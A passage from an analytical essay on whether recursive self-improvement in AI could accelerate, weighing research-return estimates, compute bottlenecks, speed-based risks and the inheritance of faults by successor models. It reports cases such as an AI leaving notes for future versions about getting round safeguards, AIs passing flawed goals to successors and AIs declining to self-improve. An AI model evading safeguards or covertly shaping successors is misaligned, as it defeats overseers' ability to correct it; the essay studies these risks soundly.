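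Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would be if the central estimates were right and nothing else slowed it. Averaging across the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

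The result is very sensitive to *r*. If we keep β at 1 and set *r* to 0.73, the bottom of the range for computer vision, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take eight years.

The average λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, but λ is supposed to be at most 1. Ho and Whitfill recognise that this is unrealistic. They don't have enough data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable than either estimate alone.

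The estimate of *r* may be too low or too high. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", a technique that owes a lot to computer vision. If research in the neglected fields grew more slowly, the true *r* would be higher than the estimate. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing rapidly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on it. If so, a loop running on a fixed stock of computers would do worse than the historical figures suggest.

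Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation applies at such extremes. Economists developed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion might multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

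### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If AI systems supplied unlimited thinking but the amount of compute stayed the same, would research keep getting faster?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then accelerate only if progress would have accelerated even with a constant human workforce, which they consider fairly implausible.

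Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. They then repeated the estimate, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run close in size to its largest models. Those models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive, even though compute was getting cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

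The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models, and 27 yearly observations are too few to settle that. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. Even the one-third figure is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

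Small experiments are promising partly because researchers can already use very small ones to predict some results at large scale. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson add, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs cheaper. But if a company uses those savings to train a more capable model, experiments at that model's scale will be more demanding too. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains alone don't remove the bottleneck if they help research and training equally.

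Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which a lack of compute slows research without stopping it. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory. If only the other third, labour, can grow, the effective returns to research are a third of the original estimates. This one correction, with plausible numbers, lowers the figure for language models from 1.89 to about 0.63, and the others also end up below 1, so the loop fades instead of accelerating.

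Even if compute puts a hard ceiling on the pace of software progress, that ceiling might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers using today's compute could speed up software progress about 30 times if compute is a fairly mild constraint, and about 6 times if it is a stronger one. A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the model, but less so if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest AI models.

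### Before full automation

Estimates of *r* describe what would happen once AI does all the research. Two papers from autumn 2026 address whether the loop could sustain itself before then.

Tadepalli (2026) begins *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by criticizing Jones's model. If only the total amount of research labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

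Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for the loop to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people hold up progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computers over more and more tasks. The loop can keep accelerating without full automation, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough. The limits on the automated share in the earlier table are therefore less final than they look.

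Tadepalli's central estimate of returns is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency estimate is close to 1 because AI systems have been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence, 49% of them produced an explosion, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the need for experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer the objection from bottlenecks.

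Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or compute. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. They use past data to estimate how much research improves algorithms and how much those improvements raise the index. They conclude that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

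For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic staff later put the productivity gain from using Claude at about fourfold. That works out to about 9% per point, and they think the staff were probably overestimating. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

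This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period, but the margin is smaller than it seems. The 9% is an average, and recent points may have been worth more than earlier ones. The threshold also depends on an estimate that returns to research are exactly 1. If they were 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would be enough to sustain the loop.

The loop might also stay above the threshold only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of the work more than others. By Amdahl's law, once AI has made one part of training very cheap, further progress on that part barely reduces the total cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its efficiency.

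A spurt could also be narrow, if AI improves much faster at tasks where a computer can check the result than at other tasks. An explosion in programming ability matters for safety mainly if it also improves other abilities, such as doing science or making weapons, and Chalmers's weaker argument depends on that link.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Under the simple equation, capability passes every finite level in a finite time when *p* is above 1. In the row of the table where *p* is 1.5, all the doublings together take only 2 units of time, however many there are. The curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote or singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. But the equation might still fit well for a long stretch of the climb, so it matters what would produce such a curve.

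Ord first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for an asymptote. The equation leaves out this case because it allows only powers of *A*. One example is a rate of improvement equal to *A* times the logarithm of *A*, which could occur if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. Capability then squares in each equal period, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The growth rate rises forever, but capability is finite at every date.

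The second result is that there is no asymptote if the generation time, the time each cycle of improvement takes, can't fall below some minimum. The equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each improvement instantly helped to make the next. In practice someone, or some AI system, has to build the improved version and put it to work. With a minimum generation time, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. An asymptote requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.

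Suppose the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles would fit into two years. If the cycles instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they would still become as short as you like, but their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote. The size of the gains hardly matters, and the gain per cycle can even shrink, as long as capability grows without limit.

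Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might revise the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if the slower loops made no progress.

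If the halving cycles described earlier could never be shorter than a week, the first six would take just under two years, and after that there would be one a week. If each cycle doubled capability, growth would then become exponential, with a doubling time of one week. Ord finds a path of this general shape plausible, in which growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as the cycles get shorter, continues at a much faster but steady rate, and finally levels off as the technology approaches some limit. That limit might be well short of the best possible intelligence, for example if the AI lacks the training data to learn certain skills.

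### What fading means for the criterion

A loop that fades is less concerning than one that accelerates because each doubling takes longer than the last, which gives people more time to notice what the technology can do and to respond. This is another reason to limit the sufficiency claim to technologies whose loops could run a long way.

How far a loop runs matters as well as whether *p* is above or below 1. Eurisko faded after a few rounds and posed no danger. The loop with an *r* of 0.73 also fades, yet in eight years it would make software about 500 times as good. Ord argues that even a one-off speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

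Nobody yet knows whether AI research is a loop that speeds up or one that fades. The published ranges for *r* mostly include 1, and a plausible correction for compute moves all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from one side of 1 to the other. Better data would help, but Ord shows that it can't fully settle the question in advance, because whether growth explodes depends on the loop's whole course and measurements cover only the part that has already happened. Progress that is slow now could speed up later, and a period of acceleration could prove temporary.

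Two centuries of experience with machine tools make a sudden acceleration there unlikely. We have no comparable record for AI research when a large share of it is automated, so the case for giving it special attention has to rest on the possibility that the loop will accelerate. How much precaution that possibility justifies depends on what a fast loop could do.

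## The argument from speed

People usually worry about a fast loop because the institutions that would have to deal with its results would not speed up with it. We can state the worry as an argument for the sufficiency claim, which holds that any technology capable of recursive self-improvement deserves special safety attention:

1. Safety measures, laws and institutions adapt at roughly human pace.
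2. A self-improving technology can change faster than that.
3. Harms from it can be too large to correct afterwards.
4. So precautions must be in place before the loop runs.

A one-off tenfold speed-up would be enough for this argument, so it doesn't depend on whether AI research keeps speeding itself up. But the premises are much more plausible for some harms than for others.

### What would not speed up

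In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. The problem arises if technology speeds up and people don't, because a tenfold acceleration would then be like living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide.

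Some institutional delays exist only because of rules. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government that saw an emergency coming could shorten the notice period. Other delays are much harder to remove. Anthropic gives the example of learning what a drug does over decades of use, which greater intelligence cannot speed up.

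The obvious reply to premise 1 is that AI can speed up defence too. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest using AI to automate safety research, to stop people from ordering the ingredients of a pandemic virus, and to inspect weapons sites without leaking secrets. They stress the order in which capabilities arrive. Speeding up a defensive tool by even a few weeks could matter a lot if the tool then arrives before the threat it counters. Developers can often speed up such tools on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require everyone to agree.

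Chan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. In other fields, defence relies more than attack on physical work that AI can't accelerate as much. For example, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

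An invented example shows how much this asymmetry can matter. Suppose a weapon takes 36 months to develop, all of it research. A defence against it takes 24 months, of which 80% is research and 20% is manufacturing and distribution. If both projects start at the same time, the defence is ready a year before the weapon. Now suppose AI makes research on both ten times faster. The weapon takes 3.6 months and the defence takes 6.7, so the defence arrives about three months too late. The delay is another case of Amdahl's law, because manufacturing and distribution still take 4.8 months. With these figures, the defence would stay ahead only if manufacturing and distribution made up less than about 6% of its original 24 months.

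People can slow down automated defence even in cybersecurity, which should be its best case. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

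So premise 1 is too strong if it applies to all safety measures, since some could become much faster. The argument needs only the weaker claim that some essential part of the defence still proceeds at human speed. That seems true of defence against pandemics and at least partly true of defence against cyberattacks.

### Whether harm has to wait for adoption

An important objection to premise 2 is that technology doesn't affect the world until people use it, and people are slow to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities improve. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

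Narayanan and Kapoor had made the underlying argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so faster progress in a laboratory does not by itself bring faster effects outside. As part of their evidence, they list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old, and safety is a major reason newer ones are adopted slowly. One tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

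Anthropic expects much faster progress in AI itself, but it agrees with some of this. It expects that even if AI research became fully automated, bottlenecks outside the laboratory would determine how quickly most people's lives change.

However, slow organisations also supply most of the defences. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to adopt better infection controls. The objection therefore weakens premise 2 but strengthens premise 1. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform.

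The objection works best for harms that can happen only after many organisations have changed. Mass unemployment is one, since employers would first have to reorganise their work around AI. It works less well for harms that a small group could cause with a system it already controls. For example, a group could release an engineered virus without needing customers or a regulator's approval.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, takes this reply further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. When the group wrote, good AI tools for detecting sepsis still did not exist, but it cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. In its scenario for how AI transforms the world, only the AI companies, the government and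 the military have to adopt AI quickly.

This argument is convincing for AI companies. They face little regulation, they are good at using AI, and they already use their latest models to build the next ones. The self-improvement loop therefore doesn't depend on anyone else adopting the technology. The evidence about governments is weaker. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but that is weak evidence of whether they would let it make important decisions. The project also expects superintelligent AI to help companies overcome other bottlenecks, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues criticise this way of thinking because it treats superintelligence as all-powerful and so assumes away every practical obstacle.

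Premise 2 therefore holds for some harms and not others. AI's effects on employment, medicine and most of the economy could lag far behind its capabilities, while its effects on hacking or weapons design might not.

### Losing the warnings

As Ord warns, larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from AI systems of intermediate power. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months. If progress became ten times faster, each release would contain 40 months of progress at the old rate. That would be like going straight from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the models of July 2026. The company could keep the steps at their old size by releasing models more often, but people would then have less than two weeks to learn about each one before the next.

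The public might never see the intermediate models. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the forecaster Eli Lifland with the point that a company may withhold a model because it is too dangerous to release, yet keep using it for AI research. The gap between the company's own models and everyone else's could then widen. Withholding the model might prevent some misuse but would also leave society with less warning.

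After a dangerous capability first appears, it usually takes some time before many people can use it. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a similar model can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In the meantime, power companies can improve their cybersecurity, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and build systems to detect outbreaks.

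Faster progress would shorten the buffer, meaning the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. If a capability has to become a thousand times cheaper before a small criminal group can afford it, and costs fall tenfold each year, the buffer lasts three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability has recently been falling at about that rate. If the decline became ten times faster, the buffer would last less than four months. Toner favours making the most of these buffers over trying to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely, but concedes that adaptation might fail if AI advanced very quickly and several threats arrived together.

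### When a small lead becomes decisive

Speed could also change who holds power. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, open models would be behind by what is now 40 months' worth of progress, so the gap in capability would be far larger. Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

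Chan and colleagues worry that such a gap would weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, which "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Rivals that expected this might threaten or attack the state before it gained that lead.

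Similar problems could arise within a country. People with privileged or secret access to the most advanced AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, if AI did more of the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. This last danger doesn't depend much on speed, because it would exist even if the automation took fifty years, although legislatures would then have more time to set limits.

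A four-month lead is temporary if the loop levels off, because the followers will reach the same level shortly after the leader. The lead is then decisive only if the leader uses it to do something that others can't reverse. That might be difficult in conventional warfare, because new weapons need factories and materials, which AI may not be able to supply quickly. A cyberattack needs much less of either, so it is a more plausible way to exploit a short lead. Chan and colleagues also note that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that gains in capability could make the world more stable in fields where defence has the advantage.

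### Harms that nobody can correct

Premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two. A self-improving chess program could become a thousand times better overnight and still harm nobody. People can also sometimes quickly stop the damage from a careless deployment. The AI Futures Project describes an untested update that led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours, until its owners took it down. They could do that because they still controlled the system, and because offensive posts don't spread on their own the way a virus does.

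The premise is more plausible for a pandemic, a war between major powers or a lasting seizure of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse add decisions that may be hard to reverse even if nobody intends harm, such as what rights to give digital minds and who can own resources in space. Whether a technology could lead to any of these depends mostly on what it can do, and a loop that improves only narrow skills might never lead to them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

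Speed matters because it can turn a correctable harm into an uncorrectable one. Health officials can contain an outbreak of twenty cases by tracing each patient's contacts. If they respond only after it has reached twenty thousand, the same method may fail, even though the disease is no more deadly.

### Before the loop runs, or while it runs

The conclusion is that precautions must be in place before the loop runs. This could mean only that governments must be ready to act, with plans, legal powers and trained staff. It could also mean that they must restrict the technology before there is clear evidence of danger.

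Chan and colleagues mainly argue that governments should prepare legal, institutional and physical safeguards in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because these safeguards can take years to establish. The argument from speed supports this well, since governments lose little by having an emergency plan they never need.

Early restrictions are harder to justify, since they delay benefits such as new medicines whether or not the danger is real. They make sense if waiting for evidence would leave too little time to act on it. That could happen with AI, because companies use their most advanced systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over a substantial share of AI research without outsiders being able to see it. But better reporting might solve part of this problem with fewer drawbacks than restricting the research.

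It is also unclear when precautions would have to be in place. Weak forms of the self-improvement loop are arguably running already, so a rule requiring precautions before the loop starts would come too late. A more useful rule would require them before the loop becomes fast enough to outpace the response.

### Is the argument about self-improvement?

The reasons so far apply even if the technology does not improve itself. In the earlier calculation, for example, the weapon would arrive before the defence no matter what made research ten times faster.

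MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a conservative scenario in which AI can do as much research as all human researchers combined, but there is no feedback loop in software and the largest training runs have stopped growing. Each year, AI systems still become 2.5 times as efficient, and the computing power available to run them doubles. Total research effort by AI therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They estimate that a 600-fold increase in total research effort would be enough to produce a century of technological progress in ten years if research required only thinking. They expect physical experiments to slow progress considerably, but still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

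The scenario is somewhat artificial. Someone has to find those yearly efficiency gains, and if AI could do as much research as all of humanity, it would be strange if none of that research were on AI. Kapoor and colleagues would also question whether so much research could change society that quickly. But the scenario shows that very fast progress might need only a weak loop, or none.

If so, the argument from speed supports a different criterion, which is that a technology deserves special attention if it could cause irreversible harm before people could put a defence in place. Recursive self-improvement would be neither sufficient nor necessary to meet it. Lathes and chess programs would not qualify merely because they had a self-improvement loop, while a technology without one could qualify if it could cause such harm quickly enough.

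The loop would still be useful as a warning sign. Other causes of fast progress tend to be visible and to run into limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before reaching limits such as the supply of electricity. A government can watch companies build the data centres and power stations for these runs years ahead. A software loop could speed up progress using computers that a company already owns, with few signs visible to outsiders. Past rates of progress would also be a poor guide to future ones, so a government that had planned around the recent trend could have much less time to respond than it expected.

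A regulator who cared only about speed would therefore have good reason to monitor recursive self-improvement, but would give the same attention to anything else that moved as fast and could do as much damage. To show that recursive self-improvement deserves attention for its own sake, proponents of the criterion need to identify a danger that would remain even if the process were slow. One candidate is Ord's example of a misaligned AI that corrupts its successors.

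## The argument from inherited faults and lost understanding

An AI system with the wrong goals could build those goals into its successor even if the work took ten years. This possibility supports a second argument for the sufficiency claim, which doesn't depend on speed:

1. A safety test covers only the version that people tested.
2. A self-improving technology replaces that version with one its makers did not design.
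3. Flaws in its aims can pass to later versions, by accident or on purpose.
4. People understand each version less well than the one before.
5. So ordinary testing cannot show that the whole process is safe.

Ordinary testing relies on a stable design, as aircraft certification shows. A regulator certifies a particular aircraft design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. Individual aircraft wear out, but mechanics can compare each one with the approved design, and every year of flying adds to what people know about that design. If an aircraft could redesign its own wings between flights, it would soon no longer match the design the regulator certified.

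### What a test of one version covers

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a toy example that supports premise 1. Two self-modifying agents start out identical, get identical results on the same tests, and produce identical first successors. In the next round, one improves further and the other stays the same, and no test of the original could have told them apart. The example concerns improvement, but the same problem arises for safety because the first version's behavior need not determine a later version's behavior. The result assumes no restrictions on how the agents change, so strict limits on updates might restore some of the guarantee.

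A related problem shows up in working systems. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding tests and its potential to improve itself.

The obvious remedy is to test every version. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that developers must renew safety training for each saved version of a model, because safety doesn't necessarily carry over from the last one. Testing would make premise 2 harmless if testers could find every flaw before a version did any work. But a company can use a new model to help build the next one before outsiders have examined it, and any flaw that the company's own tests missed can then affect the next model.

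An AI can pass a flaw to its successor without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI grades the answers that train its successor, and gives slightly too much credit to answers that sound confident. The successor learns to sound confident, and may give even more credit for confidence when it grades answers for the next version. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a similar effect, in theory, for systems that improve against a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Because the proxy differs from the real objective, performance on the real objective can get worse even if the system's goals never change.

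Passing on a flaw deliberately is harder. The system would need to have goals of its own, understand that it was shaping its successor, and get the changes past the people in charge. Schlak (2026), in Der Spiegel, relays a Reuters report that an AI system at OpenAI had left notes for future versions about getting round internal safeguards. People can find and delete a note much more easily than they can detect a change in a successor's goals.

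### Fifty redesigns

A safety standard that seems very high for one version can be too low for a long series, because small risks add up. If each redesign preserves some safety property, such as accepting correction from people, with probability 0.99, the property survives 50 redesigns with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To raise that to 0.99, each redesign would have to preserve the property with probability about 0.9998.

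Nobody has measured these probabilities. The calculation also makes the questionable assumptions that each redesign carries an independent risk and that a lost property never comes back. The table shows how much the result changes under other invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the version after 50 redesigns has the property |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of loss each time, no repair | 61% |
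| Chance of loss starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth with each redesign, no repair | 12% |
| 1% chance of loss each time, and a lost property has a 10% chance of returning at each redesign | 91% |
| 99% chance that the method always works, 1% chance that it always fails | 99% |

We might expect the second row if premise 4 is true and people get worse at checking each version. The last row shows why independence matters. If every redesign uses the same method and the only question is whether that method works, the risk doesn't accumulate, and ten successful redesigns are good evidence that the eleventh will succeed.

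Some faults are likely to be fixed. A bug that makes an AI worse at mathematics also hinders its research, so whoever designs the next version has a reason to fix it. But a changed goal doesn't make the system any worse at pursuing the goal it now has, so the system would have no reason of its own to change back. People would have to notice the fault and correct it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that correction could also get harder. If there is no limit to how far an agent can expand or reshape what it is able to learn, a finite amount of correction may no longer generalise to new situations.

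Repair can also come too late. In the third row, the chance that the property was never lost is still only 61%. If a single bad version could do irreversible harm, a later version that is probably safe doesn't help much.

On the other hand, designers may be able to make good properties hereditary. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a mathematical method for modifying a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates and is penalised for creating agents that don't. The property then passes to every successor. However, the method assumes a known list of the actions that would create an agent that doesn't accept updates, and the paper leaves a full definition of that list to later work. The method also only specifies the goal, and in practice much of the difficulty is in training a system that actually pursues it.

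### Trusting a successor that reasons better

The argument so far hardly depends on the technology improving, since a technology that changed at random could also lose a safety property. Improvement adds another difficulty, because each version has to judge, or help people judge, a successor that can reason in ways it can't.

Researchers have studied this problem in an idealised form, in which an AI acts only after proving that the action is safe and is considering whether to build a more capable successor with the same rule. The AI cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the Vingean principle, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The AI therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever its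 successor proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents the AI from getting that guarantee in the obvious way. The theorem implies that no consistent set of rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic can prove the general statement "whatever these rules prove is true". The rules can establish this only for particular claims that they can already prove. The AI therefore can't prove that a successor with the same rules is trustworthy, and a successor with stronger rules is no easier to trust.

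An agent that must prove its successor safe can trust one that uses a weaker logical theory than its own. But if every agent in a long line has to prove its successor safe, each must use a weaker theory than the last. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains this problem, called the "Löbian obstacle", in its account of work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A successor with a weaker theory could still think faster or know more, but this is an odd restriction on a process that is supposed to improve reasoning.

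The wider field is called "tiling agents" because it aims for a property to repeat from one agent to the next, like identical tiles across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a research proposal, defines a set of properties as tiling if, once both predecessor and successor have them, no self-modification will change them. The proposal also frames the question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another. Abram Demski, who works on this, is now trying to model when human scientific progress should trust AI progress, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*.

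The Löbian obstacle does not stop anyone from building self-improving AI. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and AI companies today accept new models based on tests. There may also be ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief face it and proposes two that avoid it.

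*The Self-Improvement Problem* finds further limits in computability theory, the study of what programs can work out, including about other programs. Such limits generally rule out a checker that works for every possible modification, but not checking the few modifications a company wants to make.

People probably can't be certain about a more capable successor, so they will have to rely on evidence. They already do this with human experts, by looking at their record and at whether other experts agree with them. A newly built successor has no record, and its predecessor's record is useful only to the extent that the two are alike.

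### Whether AI systems would refuse

An AI might not build a successor it can't be sure of. Salib argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. A more capable AI could threaten the system that built it, just as it could threaten people.

An AI that copies its goal into a better system can create a rival. Salib gives the example of an AI that gets credit for the paperclips it makes. A better AI with a copy of that goal would get credit only for the paperclips that *it* makes, so the two would compete for the same resources. They could instead share a single measure of success, but training can leave an AI with goals that merely correlated with success. Natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes, for example, and we ended up wanting food and sex. To pass on its real goals, the AI would first have to find them inside its own network, which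 is one of the hardest parts of making any AI safe.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align a more capable system with its own goals. Salib rates three of the six possible orders as highly dangerous to people, because in them the AI can align a successor before it has any reason to stop. But he thinks the AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last, in which case it would hold off. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if AI systems get their way.

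That condition is the main weakness of the argument. In 2026, people at AI companies decide whether to build the next model, and AI systems do part of the work. Salib pointed out that GPT-4 could explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. By August 2026, much more capable systems were helping with most of Anthropic's research and development, so being able to explain the danger evidently doesn't make a system refuse to help. These systems may have no goals they want to protect, or may not act on the ones they have. Salib's argument could still apply to future systems with more stable goals and more say over what they work on, but a company could retrain a model that refused.

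Beren, a blogger who made a similar point in 2020, drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. If the first AI is safe, it will build a successor only if it can make that one safe too, and the same will hold for each later system. People would then have to solve the safety problem only once. This works only if every system is very good at judging its successor, which is the problem of trust again. Beren also noted that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, may survive redesign more easily than complicated human values. If so, the systems that judged self-improvement safest for their own goals could be the ones people should worry about most.

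Salib's argument reduces the worry about deliberate inheritance, since a system that can't reliably pass on its goals has less to gain from trying. But it does little about accidental inheritance, because a system may not detect a slight bias in its own grading.

### Improvement without a persisting agent

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether there needs to be a "self" with goals to pass on. He expects AI research to become automated through many separate specialised tools for tasks such as proposing designs, running tests and writing code. The technology as a whole would improve itself, but no single program would have to survive from one generation to the next.

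In Drexler's picture, the systems that develop AI are separate from the products they develop, and "stable systems build stable systems". A translation service takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. It may need to know a lot about the world, but it doesn't need long-term plans. Because the service doesn't change during use, developers can test it thoroughly beforehand, much as engineers test an aircraft. Developers can also have competing systems check each other's work. Drexler thinks collusion among such systems would be fragile if they are different enough.

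This is a strong reply to the fear of one AI passing its goals to its successors. It is weaker against other faults, which can be passed on without an agent. Suppose twenty services all rely on the same faulty test for harmful behaviour. None of them has goals of its own, but every service that passes can have the same fault that the test misses, including the services that build new services. Using several independent tests would help, but only if someone made sure they stayed that way.

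Drexler accepts that some arrangements of harmless components could behave in unexpected ways. He also writes that "there is no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe general agents, and that the services would make such agents easier to build. His model does not remove premise 4 either, because he expects people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results, which may leave fewer people who know how the systems work inside.

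He also argued that general agents would offer no compelling practical advantage over services. Companies have since built and sold general-purpose agents, and Anthropic uses its own general models to help develop the next ones. His proposal is still a useful alternative that companies or regulators could choose, but it is no longer a good description of where AI development is heading.

### Turning the loop on safety

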